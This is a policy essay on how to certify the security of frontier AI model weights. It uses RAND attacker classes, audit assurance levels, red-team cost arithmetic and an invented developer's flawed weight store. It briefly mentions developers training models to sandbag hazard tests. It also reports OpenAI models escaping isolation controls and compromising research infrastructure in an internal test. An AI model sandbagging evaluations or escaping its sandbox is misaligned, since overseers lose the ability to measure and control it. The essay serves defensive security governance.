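Section 1513 of the defence act requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. The section covers model weights as part of the AI system, which avoids one of CMMC's problems, that privately developed weights are usually neither FCI nor CUI. Building on CMMC would give auditors a familiar list of measures to check, but it would not by itself show which attackers those measures stop. The department has also suspended the outside assessments that would have provided the strongest evidence that the measures exist.

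### The reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions.

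Critics took the result as evidence of neglect. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below what they would need against a state such as China. She thinks stronger security would involve cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These steps could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to share classified assessments of the threat. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

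Anthropic disputed how the critics described the assessments. It said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

Anthropic had already written in August that it could not stop the most capable states, so the two sides disagree mainly about SL3. A claim that a system can probably stop a crime syndicate or a disloyal insider needs evidence of how the real system responds to an attack. Reviewers outside the company can read its policies and interview people who know it, but they can't see whether an engineer has left a server open or whether an alarm works. They could rate the company too low because they didn't know about a protection, or too high because they believed in one that doesn't work.

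Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason to treat the rating as uncertain, but it is not evidence that the company has reached SL3. The published list of attackers Anthropic promises to stop gives some reason to doubt that it has, since the list excludes insiders with access to the weights. But Anthropic may still be able to stop some attackers it has not promised to stop, for example because a second person has to approve access to the weights.

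Rosen's word "fully" could also mean that the companies lack some of the measures on RAND's SL3 list. That would be a different finding from weak overall resistance, because RAND lets a company use other methods to stop the same attackers. A reviewer could therefore be right that measures are missing even if the company is right that it can resist those attackers.

The defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score for its compliance with NIST SP 800-171 that was wrong by 246 points, and an outsider who saw only that score could not have corrected it. The SL3 benchmark already includes a break-in test by an elite team. The public would learn more about either company from the results of such a test than from another outside estimate.

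The New York Times reported on the same day that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach sensitive networks at the CIA and FBI. If correct, the report strengthens the case for defending weights against states, but it doesn't help establish whether either company is at SL3. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that day that independent evaluators should have access to developers' internal systems to assess their models and safety measures. If that access included the systems that hold the weights, evaluators could collect the evidence that Anthropic says RAND did not have.

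## Four possible certificates for weight security

If independent evaluators get access to the systems that hold model weights, someone will have to decide what they should certify. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This section uses an invented developer, Larkfield, to show how useful different certificates would be.

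Larkfield keeps the weights of its best model, Lark-1, in the weight store, a guarded part of a data centre. The weights are an encrypted two-terabyte file, and a cryptographic module with a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate holds the keys. A limit on outgoing data is meant to keep anyone from sending the file elsewhere. Four hundred staff have some form of access: 344 can only send the model questions, 50 are researchers who run their own code on the weights, and six are administrators who maintain the servers. Government testers have found that Lark-1 could significantly help someone with limited skills make a biological weapon.

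The store has one serious flaw. Any of the six administrators can tell the module to decrypt the weights, lift the limit on outgoing data and send the file to an outside server, without anyone else's approval.

| What the certificate measures | What it would say |
|---|---|
| Model hazard | Lark-1 is a Hazard Level 3 model on a scale of 1 to 4 |
| Mechanism strength | A FIPS 140-3 Level 3 module holds the keys to Lark-1's weights |
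| Attacker class | The weight store can probably stop crime syndicates and disloyal insiders (OC3) |
| Depth of evidence | An independent auditor spent four months examining Larkfield's security |

The flaw makes only the attacker-class certificate false. The other three remain true because Lark-1 is just as dangerous with or without the flaw, the module is well made, and the auditor did spend four months there. This is a good reason to certify the attacker class, but that certificate is the hardest to check.

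### Rating the model

AI companies currently decide for themselves how dangerous their models are. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for US federal rules, would give that decision to the government. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, along with the safeguards that each level requires. They would have six months to publish the levels. The proposal is based on the US Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

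The public would learn from a hazard rating how much harm a theft could do, but not how likely a theft is. Larkfield could move Lark-1 to an office laptop and the model would still be Hazard Level 3.

The rating is also harder to check than a nuclear one. An inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building holds. If testers can't get Lark-1 to help with a weapon, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists abilities that take sophisticated prompting among the things a short audit can miss. Regulators could instead base the rating on the amount of computing used in training, as *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests for one possible regime. An auditor can count this, but it is only a rough guide to what a thief could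 do with a particular model.

A hazard rating can turn out to be too low if users discover a dangerous ability months after the tests. It can also overstate what a thief would gain. *After Mythos*, from the think tank IAPS, puts China's AI about seven or eight months behind the American frontier. A Chinese company that stole Lark-1 a year after its release might learn little that it couldn't already learn in China, even though the model would be no less dangerous.

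A developer that wanted a lower rating could train its model to do badly on the tests, which is called sandbagging. It could also remove dangerous material from the training data, which might make the model safer. Testers would have to tell whether a low score came from sandbagging or from a safer model. The November proposal would help by placing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to models during development.

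### Rating the key module

The module's certificate is the easiest to check, because an accredited laboratory has already tested the module. The certificate is also the least informative about theft, because Larkfield has to decrypt the weights and load them into its AI chips to run the model. A thief who reaches the computers containing those chips doesn't need to attack the module.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. One of their examples is a company that protects its public product well and its weight storage badly. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which a contractor's access let outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The outsiders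 reportedly reached the model but not its weights. A contractor's access could also expose weights, however, and a stronger key module would not prevent that.

A broader certificate could grade every mechanism in the store, including approvals and network limits, and use the lowest grade as the overall grade, as FIPS 140-3 does. This would catch the administrators' power to act alone, provided the standard required a second approval. Such standards can also become outdated. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the US government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

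Larkfield could keep its module certificate without becoming any safer, for example by leaving an unencrypted copy of the weights on a research server.

### Rating the audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which have nothing to do with NIST's Authentication Assurance Levels. They grade how much confidence an audit of an AI company can give:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may still miss | Estimated cost |
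|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, from outside, and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Several systems in more depth, internal records, staff in many roles | Problems in areas not sampled, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
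| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks built into hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027. They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

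The levels cover the safety of a whole company, including misuse of its models and harm to its users. AAL-1 is of little use for weight security because its auditor mostly sends questions to a model, and could not learn from Lark-1's answers that an administrator can copy the model's weights. An AAL-2 auditor reads internal records and interviews staff, and might well discover this.

But Larkfield would have had an AAL-2 audit whether or not the auditor found the flaw. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could, in principle, conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company that published only the audit's level could therefore advertise an audit it had failed. It could also steer the auditor towards its best-run system and away from an experimental copy of the model.

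Brundage and colleagues have a good answer to the problem of changing systems. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, if Larkfield's auditor based a finding on the assumption that only two copies of the weights exist, the finding would lapse when an engineer made a third.

### Rating the attacker

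Governments and the public mainly want to know whether somebody will steal Lark-1, and the attacker class is the closest measure of that. OC3 may be enough for a government worried about criminals, but one worried about foreign intelligence services needs OC4 or OC5. The developer can choose its own protections, but it can't ignore a weakness just because the weakness is outside a product's boundary. A software bug, an unlocked door or a disloyal administrator could each make the certificate's claim false.

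The most direct check would be to attack the store as a real attacker would. At OC3 this is expensive but possible, since ten skilled people could do it in several months. At OC4 the attackers can intercept communications, and no private auditor has that power. An auditor also can't lawfully blackmail an engineer or spend a decade placing a spy at one of Larkfield's suppliers.

Even a realistic attack would prove less than it seems to. Suppose that "likely" means stopping more than half of all OC3 operations. A store that stopped exactly half would survive a single test half the time. The auditor would need five failed attacks in a row to be about 95% confident that the store was better than this:

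0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

If "likely" means stopping at least 95% of operations, the auditor needs 59 failed attacks in a row:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

With each test costing as much as RAND's maximum budget for the class, the bills would be:

| Class | One test | 5 tests | 59 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | $1 million | $5 million | $59 million |
| OC4 | $10 million | $50 million | $590 million |
| OC5 | $1 billion | $5 billion | $59 billion |

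This assumes that the tests are independent and as good as real operations. It also leaves out the cost of hacking tools that a state already owns. If each test took a year, Larkfield would have rebuilt its store many times before the last OC4 team finished.

An auditor learns much more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If the store stopped 95% of OC3 operations, the first test would break in only one time in 20, so a break-in at the first attempt would be a strong reason to reject the claim. A developer could make its claim look better supported than it is by hiring a weak team and announcing that the attack had failed.

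### Supporting a claim that nobody can fully test

Auditors could check a list of measures instead. RAND's list for SL3 draws on NIST SP 800-171, which calls for separation of duties, so an auditor using RAND's list should discover that one administrator acting alone can release the weights. A list is cheap to audit, and two auditors should usually agree about whether a measure is in place. But whether the whole list would stop an OC3 attacker is still a matter of expert opinion.

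The people Mitch and colleagues interviewed disagreed about fixed lists. One security manager found the detailed rules for classified information easier to follow because they left little room for doubt. Others thought such rules were too rigid, or said that firms tick the boxes and assume they are secure. The rules for chemical plants instead set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft, and let each plant propose its own measures. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building could then control access to that building rather than fence the campus. But an inspector has to judge whether each plan is good enough, and inspectors may disagree.

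Red teams, which are groups of hired attackers, provide more direct evidence if the certificate also states their budget, time and starting access. A failed attempt to steal the weights means much more if the team had eight people, ten weeks, $900,000 and an administrator's login than if it was two students working for a weekend.

The login matters because a state might spend months and use up a secret software flaw to get one. An auditor can skip this stage by having Larkfield provide the login. Larkfield can also switch off one layer of security and let the team try the next, to imitate an attacker with a secret way past the first. This test shows what would happen after a partial break-in, but not how often real attackers would get that far or how many layers a state could defeat at once.

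Government teams could test security with methods closer to a state's. The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outline includes government penetration tests. IAPS wants the US National Security Agency to offer threat detection to data centres that hold advanced weights. That monitoring could add evidence about real attackers.

Larkfield could also write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence for each step. In outline, it might say:

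1. The weights can leave the store only over one network connection or on a disk.
2. The connection can carry at most 20 GB a year, which is 1% of the file.
3. Guards search everyone who leaves for disks.
4. Nobody can override these protections alone.

An outside critic can defeat this argument without stealing the weights by showing that step 4 is false, which any of the six administrators could confirm in an interview. The bigger danger is that the argument leaves something out and the critic misses it too. For example, if broken memory chips go back to their manufacturer with parts of the weights still on them, step 1 is wrong, but a critic who has never thought about repairs may accept it.

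OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The difficulty lies mainly in predicting how a model will behave. A safety case for a weight store may be a more realistic place to start, because it mostly covers physical access, networks and people, which security engineers understand better than model behaviour.

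### Do the 2024 attacker classes still hold?

AI models have become much better at hacking since RAND's experts made their estimates, so a small team may now be able to carry out attacks that used to require a large one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It distinguished finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI used about 15 tests, most of which measured exploit writing, to estimate that the model was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

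The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws made public at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already scanned it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been good at it too.

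Other measures also show fast progress. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in three of ten attempts, when no other model had ever completed it. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

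The effect on RAND's scale depends on the kind of attack. RAND gave amateurs (OC1) the lowest score, 1 out of 5, for finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. If AI raises that score to 2, RAND's rule moves the first protections against this attack from SL2 to SL1. Other SL1 measures may also be too weak now. RAND allows two weeks for installing software updates, but Epoch AI expects companies would have to fix flaws much faster once abilities like Mythos's became widely available.

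AI should make less difference to attacks that depend on people or physical access. A criminal with a better model still has to find an administrator who will take a bribe, and a spy still has to get past the guards. Human skill also continues to matter in hacking. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of these models said people had to direct them and check their results.

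The classes may also keep their order, because AI costs money to run. An OC4 operation has 1,000 times the budget of an OC2 operation, so it can run far more copies of the same model for far longer. Access to the best models is becoming less likely to separate the classes further. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, no longer believe that governments can keep the abilities of such models from people who would misuse them.

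RAND's classes describe people, with budgets and working hours, so an AI model acting as the attacker doesn't fit the scale. In an internal test with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

A certificate for OC3 therefore needs a date and a statement of which AI tools the auditor assumed the attackers would have. It also needs to expire. If hacking ability keeps doubling at a constant rate, it grows during a certificate's life by a factor of

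2^(months the certificate lasts ÷ months per doubling)

| Certificate lasts | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 3 years, as for CMMC Level 2 | 23 times | about 200 times |

A three-year certificate would require an auditor to predict attackers' tools much too far ahead. The trend is unlikely to continue exactly, and six times the ability doesn't mean six times as many thefts. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws first, as the curl example suggests.

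### Lessons from nuclear plants, hospitals and payment cards

An AI certificate's value depends on whether anyone checks properly, whatever the certificate measures. Mitch and colleagues examined US security rules in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry.

Health care shows the weakness of self-assessment. The government at first relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and other firms to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The rules cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30%, at one point to as few as 60, while reported incidents rose. Inspecting leading AI developers should be easier because there are so few of them.

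Outside checks can also fail. Firms that handle payment cards use automatic scanners to look for security weaknesses, and independent researchers found that some of these scanners missed known flaws. Some firms received certificates despite serious problems. The government approved cloud services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones.

The nuclear regulator has stronger powers. Plants must report events that could compromise security, and the regulator concentrates its inspections on plants with serious or repeated problems. It can suspend or revoke a plant's licence, though Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in most of these industries use penalties sparingly and prefer to give firms time to fix problems. That approach may suit a hospital with weak passwords, but it is riskier for Larkfield because an administrator could copy the weights before the company finished its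 repairs.

Mitch and colleagues could not tell which industry's rules produced the best security, because too little public data existed on how well the firms performed. Their study is therefore better evidence about how checks fail than about which kind of regime to copy.

### One certificate with separate entries

One certificate can show hazard, attacker class, measures and evidence separately, without merging them into a single grade. The government rates the model's hazard, and the rating determines which attackers the developer must stop. The developer claims to stop them and lists the measures that support the claim. The auditor decides whether to accept the claim and records the depth of the audit.

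Unlike the levels from the NSA's table of value and threat, this certificate would state the type of attacker assumed. It would also show the required and achieved levels separately, as IEC 62443 does.

Suppose that the rule for Hazard Level 3 is protection against OC3 attackers and an AAL-2 audit. Larkfield has one audit in June, repairs the flaw and has another in November:

| Entry | June 2026 | November 2026 |
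|---|---|---|
| Scope | All copies of Lark-1's weights, including backups, and the 400 staff with access | The same |
| Hazard | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Attackers Larkfield must stop | OC3 | OC3 |
| Claim the auditor accepts | OC2 | OC3 |
| Main measures | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 key module, limit of 20 GB a year on outgoing data; one administrator can override both | The same module and limit; two administrators must approve any override |
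| Evidence | AAL-2: four months of interviews, records and inspection | AAL-2, and a failed attack by eight people with $900,000, ten weeks, an administrator's login and the best AI tools on sale |
| Exclusions | Insiders, state operations (OC4 and OC5) | Two administrators who conspire, state operations (OC4 and OC5) |
| Result | Below the requirement | Meets the requirement |
| Expires | December 2026 | May 2027 |

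The hazard level, the module's FIPS level and the assurance level are the same in both columns, so a certificate that reported only one of them would have shown neither the flaw nor its repair.

The November certificate should say that Larkfield claims it can stop a crime syndicate, and that an AAL-2 auditor examined the claim and found it well supported. It shouldn't say that Larkfield can stop one, because nobody has shown that. If AAL-3 audits become practical, the same claim could earn a higher evidence grade without any change to the store.

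Exclusions need a limit, or developers will use them to make the claim meaningless. RAND's OC3 includes a disloyal insider, so Larkfield can't exclude attacks by a single administrator and still claim OC3. Excluding attacks by two administrators working together is more debatable, since a crime syndicate might bribe both. If the certificate states the exclusion, a government can at least object to it.

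Some events should end the certificate before May. These include keeping a copy of the weights outside the store, giving anyone new the power to override the limit, new tests that put Lark-1 at a higher hazard level, and attackers getting an AI tool much better than those the red team used. Larkfield would have to report the first two itself, and a dishonest developer might not. Only the continuous monitoring in AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be likely to detect an unreported event.

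### Objections to the combined certificate

**Cost.** An AAL-2 audit at $1 million and a red team at $900,000, twice a year, come to

2 × ($1,000,000 + $900,000) = $3.8 million

This is about 5% of the reported training cost of GPT-4, or 2% of Gemini Ultra's. The security measures themselves would probably cost more, and so would any delay to research. A large developer can afford this more easily than a start-up. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, especially those with fewer than 50 employees, see the security rules for defence work as a serious barrier. Basing the audit requirement on hazard level would help, because most small developers don't have a model like Lark-1.

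A four-month audit every six months would leave Larkfield's security team with little time for its regular work. Auditors could shorten every second audit by checking only what had changed and repeating the red-team attack with newer tools, but they might then miss an old weakness that they had also missed in the full audit.

Some readers will want a single number, and Larkfield's sales staff will be tempted to write "OC3 certified" and leave out the rest. The scheme could require them to include the evidence grade and expiry date, as in "OC3, AAL-2, to May 2027", but people would probably still shorten it. The result line is the least misleading part to quote alone because it takes the hazard into account, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

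An attacker can use a list of exclusions to find weak points, and a high hazard level to identify which weights are worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summary. Any competent spy would guess that the certificate doesn't cover conspiring administrators, so the summary can include that exclusion without naming the administrators or describing the approval system. But a company could also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing exclusion, so somebody outside the company would have to approve what the summary omits.

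**Dependence on the hazard rating.** If government testers underrate Lark-1, its weights can end up poorly protected even if every later step is done correctly. The separate entries make this mistake easier to correct, because the government can raise the hazard level without waiting for a new audit. Larkfield's certificate would then immediately show that it fell below the new requirement.

**Levels that nobody can reach.** The rule for Hazard Level 4 might demand protection against OC5, which RAND said in 2024 no company could yet provide. Every developer of such a model would then fall below the requirement. Even if critics called the scheme pointless, a government would learn from these results that no company could keep the most dangerous models from the most capable states. It would have to decide whether to let companies go on building them.
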